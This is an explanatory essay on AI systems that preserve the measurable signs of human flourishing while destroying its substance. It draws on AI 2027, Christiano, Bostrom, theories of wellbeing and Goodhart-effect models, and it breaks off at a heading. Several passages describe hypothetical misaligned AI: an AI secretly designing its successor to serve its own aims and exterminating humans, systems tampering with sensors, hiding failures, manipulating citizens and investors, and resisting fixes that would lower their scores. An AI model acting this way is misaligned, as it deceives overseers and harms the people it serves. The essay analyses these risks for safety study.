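# AI That Keeps the Measurable Signs of Human Flourishing and Loses What Matters

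## What the failure is and where the idea comes from

An AI system can act only on what it can measure or recognize, and most of what it can measure about a human life is indirect evidence of how well the person is doing, such as survey answers, smiles, approval, daily routines and customs. Theories of wellbeing disagree about what makes a life good for the person living it. Since the early 2000s, people who study the risks of advanced AI have worried that a powerful system could keep or even multiply the signs of a good life while destroying whatever makes it good.

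*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this worry with a strange and specific story. AI systems at a fictional company, OpenBrain, take over the research that produces their successors. In the ending where the company continues despite warning signs, a system named Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's aims. A later system that inherits those aims kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with engineered diseases, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035 datacenters and laboratories have spread over the Earth. Among them, bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms, look at readouts all day and excitedly approve of everything. They are there because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

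This scenario is not evidence that anything like it will happen. The writers ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took feedback from more than 100 people, and they also wrote a second ending in which humans stay in control. They compare guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The office scene is still useful because it leaves somebody nodding at a screen, whereas most stories of extinction by AI leave nothing human-looking behind.

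### Training, proxies and optimization

A modern AI system is an artificial neural network, a huge collection of numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for its behaviour. The training procedure repeatedly runs the network, scores its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Early in a language model's training, the score reflects how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. Later, it may reflect whether a program ran correctly or whether a person liked an answer. People cannot rate everything, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, on a sample of human preferences and use its predictions as the score.

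The goal the first network learns in training need not be a high score. Kokotajlo and colleagues use "drives" to mean tendencies that training strengthens because they help, such as getting clear about a task or presenting results in the best light. They suggest that a system might learn to impress and flatter people because this helps it finish its work. The reasoning that connects flattery to the work takes computation, so training gradually removes it, and the system goes on pursuing flattery for its own sake. Such a drive would explain the office creatures. Once human opinion no longer matters in practice, an audience bred to approve satisfies the drive better than people who might object.

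The score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. These proxies are reasonable because they carry some information about what they stand in for. A school that teaches well, for instance, will tend to have better test results.

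The failure starts with optimization, which means searching among possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on some quantity. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Donald Hobson suggests that a learning system controlling a city's traffic lights and told to minimize traffic jams would make people drive in circles, since a moving car does not count as part of a jam. Measured jams would go down, but nobody would get home any sooner. This weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and its goal, once something optimizes the proxy, is called the Goodhart effect. There is a formal literature on when it does harm.

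### Three conditions

With those terms in hand, the failure has a fairly exact definition. All of the following must hold:

1. The signs persist. People, or something in their place, still give satisfied answers, express approval and keep up recognizable routines and customs.
2. The substance is gone. Whatever made those lives good for the people living them is no longer there.
3. The system kept the signs because it selected for them.

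The clause about selection matters because it separates this failure from customs that sometimes outlive their purpose by accident, through inertia. A smile is ordinarily decent evidence about how a person is doing, because the things that make people smile are mostly good for them. A system that searches for smiles by any available route breaks that connection. More smiles are then very weak evidence, and running the same survey on more people does not help.

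An AI system that kills a population does not by itself produce this failure, because the signs of flourishing die with the people. On most views, that outcome is worse. *AI 2027* ends with extinction followed by the offices, which clearly have the signs and the selection. It is less clear than the scene suggests that the substance is missing. The human lives are over, but the creatures are excited, and someone who holds that feeling good is all there is to a good life might say they are doing very well. The scene fits if the good that matters is the good of the humans whom the creatures replaced, or if the creatures' contentment is hollow.

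The definition covers a miserable population only if the misery doesn't show, as when the system fixes smiles to people's faces and trains them to answer "ten out of ten" on surveys. If people complain and their survey answers fall, the case doesn't qualify, because anyone who watches the signs learns of the disaster.

It is harder to say whether the failure includes worlds where people are safe but powerless. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes several such worlds. In one, machines have cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. This is an example of the failure if a system keeps them reporting that they are content. In another, life is better than it is today, but human values are only one of many forces that decide the future. That loss of power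 counts as the failure only for someone who thinks that having a say over one's future is part of a good life.

An AI system that tampers with its own sensor is a different failure. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman quotes an earlier warning of Christiano's that faking the feed is the easier way to get a good picture, because far fewer constraints apply to what reaches a sensor than to what the world is like. The feed can then show smiling people even if nobody is smiling. A second camera, or a guard on the first, could in principle expose the fraud. Neither would help with the failure defined above, in which every camera works and the smiling people on the screen exist.

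### Bostrom's grins and his empty society

The idea goes back well before *AI 2027*. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued over what a machine trained on human smiles would make. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general pattern perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligent system satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. In one of his examples, a system given the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the goal rules out interfering with the muscles directly, the system stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is instead to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

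Each amendment rules out one solution, but the search can still find another. The paralysed grins fit the definition very clearly. The electrodes are more contentious because they produce real pleasure, so whether anything is missing depends on what makes a life good.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom considers a future with no single system in charge, in which competition among digital minds slowly drives out the traits that humans value, perhaps including consciousness. The result could be a society of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to benefit, which he likens to a Disneyland without children. This resembles the failure but isn't quite a case of it, because competition selects for whatever is productive. If some signs of a flourishing civilization survive in such a world, it is because they contribute to productivity, without any system having to aim at them.

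### Christiano's slower route

Bostrom's examples require a system powerful enough to physically alter people's faces. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a failure that could result from the use of ordinary machine learning throughout an ordinary economy. The first of his essay's two parts, "You get what you measure", directly concerns the gap between the signs of flourishing and flourishing itself. The second concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, and the *AI 2027* ending draws more on that kind of story.

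Christiano begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of him and search for whatever will move him. Someone trying to help him cannot proceed by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded, so they have to understand what they are doing. Christiano also distinguishes reducing reported crimes from preventing crime, and improving someone's reported life satisfaction from helping them live a good life.

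Institutions already lean towards the easily measured goal in each pair. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can search over a huge range of strategies and actions. In his scenario, people build proxies for what they care about and give more and more influence to systems that optimize those proxies. For a while this goes well, and people do get richer. Eventually, improving the proxies no longer advances the goals. Law enforcement that aims at fewer complaints and a greater sense of security ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Investors who want to use their profits to affect the world are surrounded by advisors who manipulate them into thinking they have done so.

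People notice some of these problems and patch them with better proxies and ad hoc restrictions. As the overall system grows more complex, people can no longer work out the patches by reasoning alone. They have to use trial and error, which again optimizes for something easy to measure. Eventually the combined optimization of millions of systems works against large attempts at repair. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because the systems are also optimizing for the appearance of prosperity.

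In the comments, Christiano says developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by having the systems do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He expects those videos to still look fine when things have gone badly wrong. His median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he does not think this failure is the most likely future.

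Clarke offers several reasons why people would not simply stop using these systems. A company or police department that gives up its optimizing system falls behind the ones that keep theirs, and those who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. The available evidence also favors the systems' defenders, who can point to security, health and life satisfaction figures that all look excellent, while a critic may have only a vague sense that something is missing. People also lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and the systems may resist a change that would lower their scores. Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained guns and tools by trading with the British, and tribes without guns suffered badly, but selling land left Māori collectively with far less control over their future.

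Clarke also gives a smaller case from policing. CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, influenced officers' pay and promotion, and officers responded by underreporting crime. In one year, according to Clarke, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent while officers put the true fall at about 40 percent. Clarke takes the figures from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, crime did fall, but the reports overstated the fall by a factor of two, which is much less severe than reported safety rising while actual safety disappears.

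Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, doubts that the failure could end with contented people and misleading statistics. He argues that optimizing most easily measured goals hard enough produces a universe tiled with "molecular smiley faces". Because living humans are a very particular arrangement of matter, he expects them to last only if some system is optimizing for their existence. He allows that decades might pass before they go extinct.

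### Objections, and how well the replies hold up

Tobias Baumann raised the central objection to Christiano's argument in the comments. He asked why powerful AI would make the problem worse, since humans also optimize for what is easy to measure, especially in organizations. He argued that if current machine learning cannot pursue hard-to-measure goals, that is a limitation of current methods, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue such goals.

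Christiano agrees that AI need not favour easy-to-measure goals, and says he is describing what he thinks is most likely to go wrong. His reason is that machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, or of choosing whatever the system predicts will work, and both procedures need some way of telling what worked. He adds that, in a real sense, getting past this limitation requires "solving alignment". The reply is fair, but it makes his claim about where AI is heading conditional on developers handing over control before they learn how to aim systems at goals they cannot score.

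John Maxwell asked why a developer could not try many measurements and keep the ones that generalize best. Jan Kulveit raised a related hope that human values might be a combination of easily measured goals and a complex model of the world, in which case good enough proxies could represent them. Both suggestions would help if some available measurement still tracks what matters after the others stop. Neither commenter shows that one does, and Kulveit says he does not know.

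*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, by the pseudonymous grue_slinky, raises an objection from history. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for a wide class of optimization problems, and he later used it to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. The anecdote suggests that people try a new tool on everything, see where it fails, and stop using it there. But Dantzig read the plan before following it, and the error was obvious. The systems Christiano describes act without waiting for someone to review their plans, and their results look good by every measure people are checking.

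The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treats the scenario as an agency problem, which is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* takes up his challenge, since economists already have a measure, "agency rents", of how much the person in charge loses to such problems. If the loss is usually modest, Christiano's scenario looks too gloomy. How reassuring this is depends on whether models of employees and contractors also apply to agents that understand the work far better than their supervisors do.

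Shulman doubts that the comfortable decline in the first part of Christiano's essay would last long. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo existing harms such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he thinks they would soon lose nearly all control. A commenter named SoerenMind answered that somewhat aligned systems may also aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan could work if people can check the systems' solutions, but SoerenMind points out that supervising the systems would then have been relatively easy in the first place.

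## What counts as a good life, and who would say that nothing is lost

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is merely useful to them or good for somebody else. Their theories of it come apart most clearly on cases where every sign of a good life is present:

1. A contented woman spends her evenings with friends who are convincing simulations. She thinks they are people.
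2. A would-be doctor gave up her plans when her country barred women from its universities. Ten years later the wish has gone, and she is content at home. Philosophers call a preference that shrinks to fit what is available an adaptive preference.
3. A clerk spends his working life checking figures that nobody uses. He believes hospitals depend on them, and he goes home proud.
4. A being laughs, chats and reports that life is wonderful, but it feels nothing.

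The example works best if the simulated friends are not conscious, because if they were, the woman might have real friends of an unusual kind. The essay *Contact with reality* suggests imagining something like cardboard cut-outs that disappear when you look away, and a machine that tampers with your judgment so that you take them for people.

### Five theories and their weak points

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out an awkward consequence of this. If an oyster feels very faint pleasure, a long enough life as an oyster is better than eighty fulfilling years as a human. John Stuart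 Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind than others, though critics suspect that he was then valuing something besides pleasure. The experience machine, discussed below, is the more damaging objection.

A hedonist would say that nothing is lost with the simulated friendships, the abandoned ambition or the useless job, as long as each person feels as good as they otherwise would have. A hedonist would also say that the unfeeling being has no wellbeing.

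Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. What they want must actually happen, but they need not know that it has. The woman wants friends and the clerk wants to help hospitals, so both are missing something without knowing it. Economists came to favour this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas people's choices reveal their preferences.

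The problem with counting satisfied desires is that desires can be easy to create. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without it. The drug is free and never runs out. If satisfied desires simply add up, the habit improves a life by one satisfied desire a day, which seems absurd. An optimizer that counts satisfied desires could easily raise its count this way.

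Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life. But an orphan who grew up in a monastery may choose to stay there only because he has no conception of being a cook or a gardener. Desire theorists can respond by counting only the desires of a fully informed person. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician challenges this version too, because she knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass at Harvard. Some people think that counting grass would be the best life for her.

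None of this helps the would-be doctor much. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a desire theory must concern desires people actually have, so giving someone what she would want if she knew more satisfies no desire. A theorist who adds up desires over a whole life can count the early frustration of her wish to become a doctor, but nothing after that wish faded.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, all three people lose something. The woman has no friends, the would-be doctor has lost an education, and the clerk's work achieves nothing. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that a contented person is missing goods she neither wants nor would enjoy. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they also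 enjoy it or want it. This view is less élitist, but it weakens the case that something is lost by the would-be doctor, who no longer wants the education and may not have enjoyed it.

The capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, starts from what people are really able to do and be. "Functionings" are a person's achievements, such as being well nourished or educated, and "capabilities" are real opportunities to achieve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no way of getting there.

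This approach is strongest on adaptive preferences. Sen documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope. A government that distributed help by how much satisfaction it produced could then give less to people in greater need because they were easier to please. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who works on the approach, reports that Sen rejected any view on which the contented slave or the oppressed housewife leads a good life. The would-be doctor has lost a capability, whatever she now feels about it.

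The main objection to the capability approach is that it leaves open which capabilities matter. Even being able to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid is technically a capability. If people's own wants determine which capabilities count, the problem of adaptive preferences returns. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account. If theorists decide instead, they can be accused of élitism. They also need a way to distinguish damaging adaptation from the ordinary kind. A person who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted too, and it would be odd to dismiss her contentment.

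In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner tries to respect a person's own view of her life without accepting every happy report. As Petersen (2009) explains, Sumner identifies welfare with happiness on the condition that the person's endorsement of her life is authentic. Roughly, her endorsement must not depend on ignorance of facts that would change how she feels about her life, and it must be her own rather than the result of manipulation or conditioning. For the woman with simulated friends, the question is how she would feel about her life if she learned the truth. Most people would be devastated, but if the truth would not change how she feels, Sumner has no grounds for saying she has lost anything.

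*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* contains what is probably the best objection, that someone has to sort flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is hard to do while leaving the person the final say about her own life. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. So conditions strict enough to exclude contentment that looks badly wrong from outside would risk overruling people.

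The verdicts below assume that the three humans feel just as good as they would have if nothing had gone wrong.

| Theory | Simulated friends | Would-be doctor | Proud clerk | Unfeeling being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | No loss | No loss | No wellbeing |
| Desire satisfaction | Loss, if she wants real friends | No loss once the wish has gone | Loss, if he wants his work to help | Depends on whether it can want things |
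| Objective list | Loss | Loss; less clear on hybrid views | Loss | Little or no wellbeing |
| Capability approach | Loss, if real friendship is out of her reach | Loss, unless current wants decide the list | Loss, if useful work is out of his reach | Unsettled |
| Authentic happiness | Loss, if the truth would upset her | Loss, if her contentment is not her own | Loss, if the truth would upset him | No wellbeing |

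### The experience machine

Only the hedonists in the table find no loss in any of the three human cases, so it matters whether hedonism is right. For decades many philosophers thought that Robert Nozick had refuted it with his experience machine, a thought experiment he introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised in *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine can give you any experiences you like, such as those of writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you don't remember plugging in. Everyone else can plug in too, so you need not stay out to look after them. In the later version, the choice is for life.

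As an argument, it goes like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only the pleasantness of experiences, as they feel from the inside, makes a life better or worse for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than an ordinary life outside.
3. So, if hedonism is true, an ordinary person would be better off plugging in.
4. Most people judge that, for their own good, they should stay out.
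5. The best explanation of that judgment is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

Lorenzo Buscicchi, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, contrasts this argument with a cruder version that infers what is valuable directly from what most people value. The cruder version fails because most people value wealth, yet someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't necessarily making a mistake. The better version relies on the fifth premise, so anyone with a rival explanation of why people refuse the machine can resist it.

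The experience machine is also a bigger problem for desire theorists than they sometimes suppose. A minority of people would happily plug in, and a desire theorist has to say that doing so would be good for them.

### What people choose when the question changes

Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the scenario by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along, by mistake. They could stay, with their memory of finding out erased, or return to their real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose to return when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was life in a maximum-security prison, and only 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

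De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes independent evidence for a similar bias. In experiments where students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10% swapped when they could do so for free. If the same reluctance makes people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is much weaker evidence about the value of reality. De Brigard still defended this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also considers risk aversion.

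His samples were tiny, though, with 24 students for each version, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. He also did not test Nozick's original question on the same population. The reversed question replaces one bias with another, because the machine is now the status quo.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom saw a single scenario. Of the 79 who got Nozick's question, 66 (84%) chose reality. In his least biased version, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he has had nearly all his best experiences. The students had to decide what was best for Boris, ignoring everyone else. About 45% of the 77 who answered this version chose reality.

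Status quo bias explains only part of that drop. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points to wording that reduced irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality. He concludes that the Boris scenario gives no strong evidence either way. That seems right, since a near-even split hardly shows that hedonism is true.

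Basil Smith offered another explanation for De Brigard's results. People leaving the machine would lose everyone they know, and wanting to keep existing relationships may be rational. Weijers followed this up with two online samples in the US. When he offered 140 people a place in a private machine, 58% thought they should stay out. When he told another 101 people that their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would be out of contact for good, only 32% thought so.

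Weijers takes this to show that people don't value reality much if their families aren't in it. The result supports hedonists only partly. The machine offered enhanced copies of family and friends in both versions, and the main difference was that the real ones were no longer available outside. That suggests many people cared whether their company was real, and in the case of the simulated friends it isn't.

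Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points to a different weakness. The machine in Weijers's Boris scenario is much more pleasant than reality, so someone could choose it while believing that reality matters somewhat but pleasure matters more. This would also explain why De Brigard's participants were much keener to avoid prison than Monaco. When Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

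There was no box for "it makes no difference", which a convinced hedonist would have ticked. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation along those lines. Buscicchi thinks the omission severely undermines the study, and adds that when happiness is equal, anyone less than completely certain of hedonism should choose reality, because they give up no happiness by doing so. Their choice therefore reveals little about how much reality matters to them. But the same reasoning applies to the woman with simulated friends. She is no happier than she would be with real ones, so even a small chance that real friendship matters in itself is a reason not to make the swap.

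### The hedonist's defence

The clerk had forty years of pride and a sense of purpose, and he felt all of it. Anyone who says his life went badly has to mean that it went badly for him, yet the useless figures never made an hour of his life worse. If a colleague told him about them on his last day, that would be the first harm he suffered. The woman with simulated friends really laughs with them and takes real comfort in them. Reviving the other woman's wish to study medicine while the universities stay closed would only give her a reason to be miserable.

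A hedonist can also explain why these cases bother people. Outside thought experiments, people with fake friends usually find out, and those who settle for little have usually missed pleasures they could have had. The cases rule out both, but people are bad at following stipulations. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine seemed to ignore some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that it would break. Philosophers may be no better. Buscicchi cites a study by Guido Löhr (2018) in which such failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did.

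Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that people who call life outside the machine better may also be making a moral judgment, because that life does some good in the world. Such a life could be more admirable without being better for the person who lives it.

Hedonists can explain where the intuition against their view comes from. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, because they can't lose themselves in a game or a friendship while checking how much they are enjoying it. Believing that friendship and achievement matter in themselves therefore makes life more pleasant. People might well believe this even if hedonism were true, so the belief is weak evidence against hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers this the hedonist's strongest reply, and criticizes the habit of dismissing hedonism after a brief discussion of the experience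 machine.

This makes the standard objection much weaker, but the positive reason to be a hedonist is still the thought that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects how their life feels. Somebody who thinks the clerk has been cheated rejects that thought, and neither side has much further argument to offer.

Hedonists also have to accept some unpopular conclusions. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a world where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that delivers constant, heroin-like pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Buscicchi warns that participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting, which the example rules out. Even so, a hedonist who rejects this future has to object to something other than how it feels to be in it.

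### Where the theories agree

Bostrom's paralysed grins are bad on all five theories. The people behind the grins are presumably terrified, so a hedonist would object. Hardly anyone wants a paralysed face, and the victims would not endorse their lives if they could speak freely. They have also lost most of what an objective-list or capability theorist cares about. The same is true when a system trains suffering people to give top marks on life satisfaction surveys. We can object to these outcomes without settling which theory of wellbeing is right. Bostrom's electrodes, however, give a hedonist no reason to object on behalf of the person who has them.

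The five theories almost agree about the unfeeling being. It has no pleasure, and no happiness in Sumner's sense. A desire theorist has to decide whether a being can want something without feeling anything. If wanting is just a disposition to pursue things, a being that usually gets what it pursues might be doing quite well. An objective-list theorist might credit it with knowledge, unless she holds a hybrid view that requires enjoyment. The capability approach grew out of concern for human freedoms and gives no clear answer about such a being. But if the being has replaced a living person, all five theories can count what that person lost, including any pleasures, projects and friendships the rest of their life would have held.

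Hedonists are the least troubled by fake friends and useless jobs, so they have to be especially strict about whether beings actually feel anything. They may accept a world full of contented, deceived people, but they would find nothing of value in a world of unfeeling beings that behave in exactly the same way.

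## Why optimizing a measure can destroy what it leaves out

Optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal in several ways, and some of these Goodhart effects do far more damage than others.

### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. It describes a hypothetical regulator who cares about some goal but can observe only a proxy for it. The regulator permits only states of the world where the proxy exceeds a chosen threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimization.

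Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a city wants to learn from its happiest neighbourhoods and picks those with the highest average life satisfaction. Some are good places to live, and others got lucky, perhaps because the interviewers came in a sunny week. If the true differences and the random errors are equally large, and both follow a bell curve, a neighbourhood that scores two points above average is probably only about one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem. But it is fairly harmless, since the chosen neighbourhoods are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart to beat. Anyone who knows roughly how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

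Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Most people who sleep five hours a night would feel better on seven. A planner who fits a straight line to that part of the range will prescribe fourteen. The planner's model is too simple, but the error is hard to see because the true curve is nearly straight over the observed range. In other cases the model is correct for the observed range, but the relationship changes beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Bostrom's paralysed grins are similar because, unlike ordinary smiles, they don't come from how people feel.

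Causal Goodhart happens when someone tries to produce a good thing by intervening on a sign that doesn't cause it. Families who get on well tend to eat dinner together, so a system that looked for families who often eat together would find many happy ones. If it made every family eat together, families who don't get on would share dinners too, and the dinners would no longer be good evidence of happiness. The same thing can happen with a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when developers optimize too hard against such models, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the system it trains will then write longer answers that are no better.

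Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with aims of its own. Suppose a city pays care homes according to how satisfied their residents say they are. Staff can coach residents or turn away gloomy applicants. Turning people away leaves every answer honest, but the average is no longer a good measure of the care. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

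Noise alone could never remove what matters from a life while preserving the measurable signs of flourishing. The other three mechanisms could, but we can't tell from their definitions how bad the result would be, because that depends on what happens to the things the proxy leaves out.

### Goods that the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) begins with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. In the paper's model, a person cares about several goods but can change the world only through a robot, and specifies only some of those goods to it. More of any good is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one good means less of another. Each good has a lowest possible level. The robot keeps increasing the value of a proxy that depends only on the specified goods.

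Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose the person forgot to mention friendship, and some friendship remains when the robot has finished. The robot could reduce friendship slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources for something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not finished. This happens even if the robot isn't hostile to friendship, as long as it has another use for the resources.

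This need not be a disaster, since the omitted goods might not matter much. The second theorem gives conditions under which it is one:

1. Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Mathematicians call this kind of condition compactness. It holds, for example, when each further unit of a good adds less and less value relative to its cost.
2. At least one omitted good can fall low enough.

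For any level of utility, however terrible, fully optimizing the proxy leaves utility below that level if the first condition holds and an omitted good's minimum possible value is low enough. This is true whichever goods the proxy includes, as long as it leaves at least one out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they tell the system only about revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls quickly. The same happens with every other pair they could have chosen.

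Suppose health, comfort, entertainment and friendship share 100 units of resources. Each good contributes the square root of its units, so each additional unit adds less than the one before, and true utility is the sum of the four contributions. Equal shares of 25 give 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20, the highest possible total. The proxy leaves out friendship, so the robot moves units from friendship to the other three goods and divides them evenly.

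| Units left for friendship | Proxy (three goods) | True utility (four goods) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility falls by about 13 percent. Most of the harm comes late. The loss from taking the first nine units from friendship is only about 0.1, while the loss from taking the last unit is about 0.9, and that unit adds less than 0.1 to the proxy. A robot that stopped one unit short would avoid about a third of the damage.

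The loss is only 13 percent because the example adds the goods together, so extra health can partly make up for missing friendship. Suppose instead that true utility is the product of the four quantities. Equal shares then give 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625. With one unit left for friendship, utility falls by 91 percent, and with none left it is zero, however much health, comfort or entertainment there is.

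Consciousness is probably the best candidate for a good that works this way, and hedonists would treat it as one. Friendship is more doubtful, since a lonely life can still contain much that is good.

### When an omission makes things worse

Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when the outcome is bad. One of his reasons is that the second theorem describes what happens if an omitted good can fall low enough, and perhaps it can't. In his example, happiness and beauty compete for resources, and a proxy counts only happiness. If the world starts with 2 of each, its total value is 4, and fully optimizing the proxy leaves no beauty and about 4.25 of happiness, a slight improvement. If it starts with 3 of each, its total value is 6, so the same outcome is considerably worse than where it began.

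The same is true of the four goods above. If a badly run society wastes 40 of its 100 units and gives each good 15, its true utility is about 15.5. A robot that put the waste to use and eliminated friendship would raise this to 17.3. Eliminating friendship would still be a mistake, because people could have had a true utility of 20, but they would be better off than if they had never built the robot.

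Compactness also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth finds this implausible, because proxies can clearly fail even if there is such a limit. He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in the best feasible worlds, at least one omitted good is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every feasible world where that good is at its minimum is worse than today's.

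If Minimal Balance holds, optimizing the proxy never reaches the best feasible world. If Actual Balance holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. When utility is a sum, Actual Balance holds for the society with equal shares of 25 but not for the wasteful one. When utility is a product, Actual Balance holds for any society that has at least a little of every good.

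Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem guarantees that the omitted good falls to its minimum and the condition stipulates that this would be worse than today. Still, it clarifies what the disagreement should be about. Whether optimizing a proxy will end badly depends on whether the proxy leaves out something whose complete loss nothing else could make up for.

Some proxies contain only signs of what matters. Health is part of what most people want, so a proxy that counts health includes something good, but a survey answer is only evidence of something good. If a system maximizes survey answers alone, everything that matters is an omitted good. Neth shows that the first theorem covers this case too, because its proof never assumes that the quantities in the proxy have value in themselves.

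However, in the model, having more of a good always uses up resources, but real goods often support each other. For example, friends help keep people healthy, so a system that maximizes health has a reason to preserve friendship. That reason lasts until the system finds a way to keep people healthy with fewer resources, and a more powerful search is more likely to find one.

Neth also stresses that these results are about the long run. They don't show how quickly the omitted goods disappear, and events outside the system's control might stop the process early. It is unclear how far such models apply to the largest disasters. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that papers on Goodhart's law, including the one with this theorem, don't directly address which models would be informative about human extinction.

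### Errors with heavy tails

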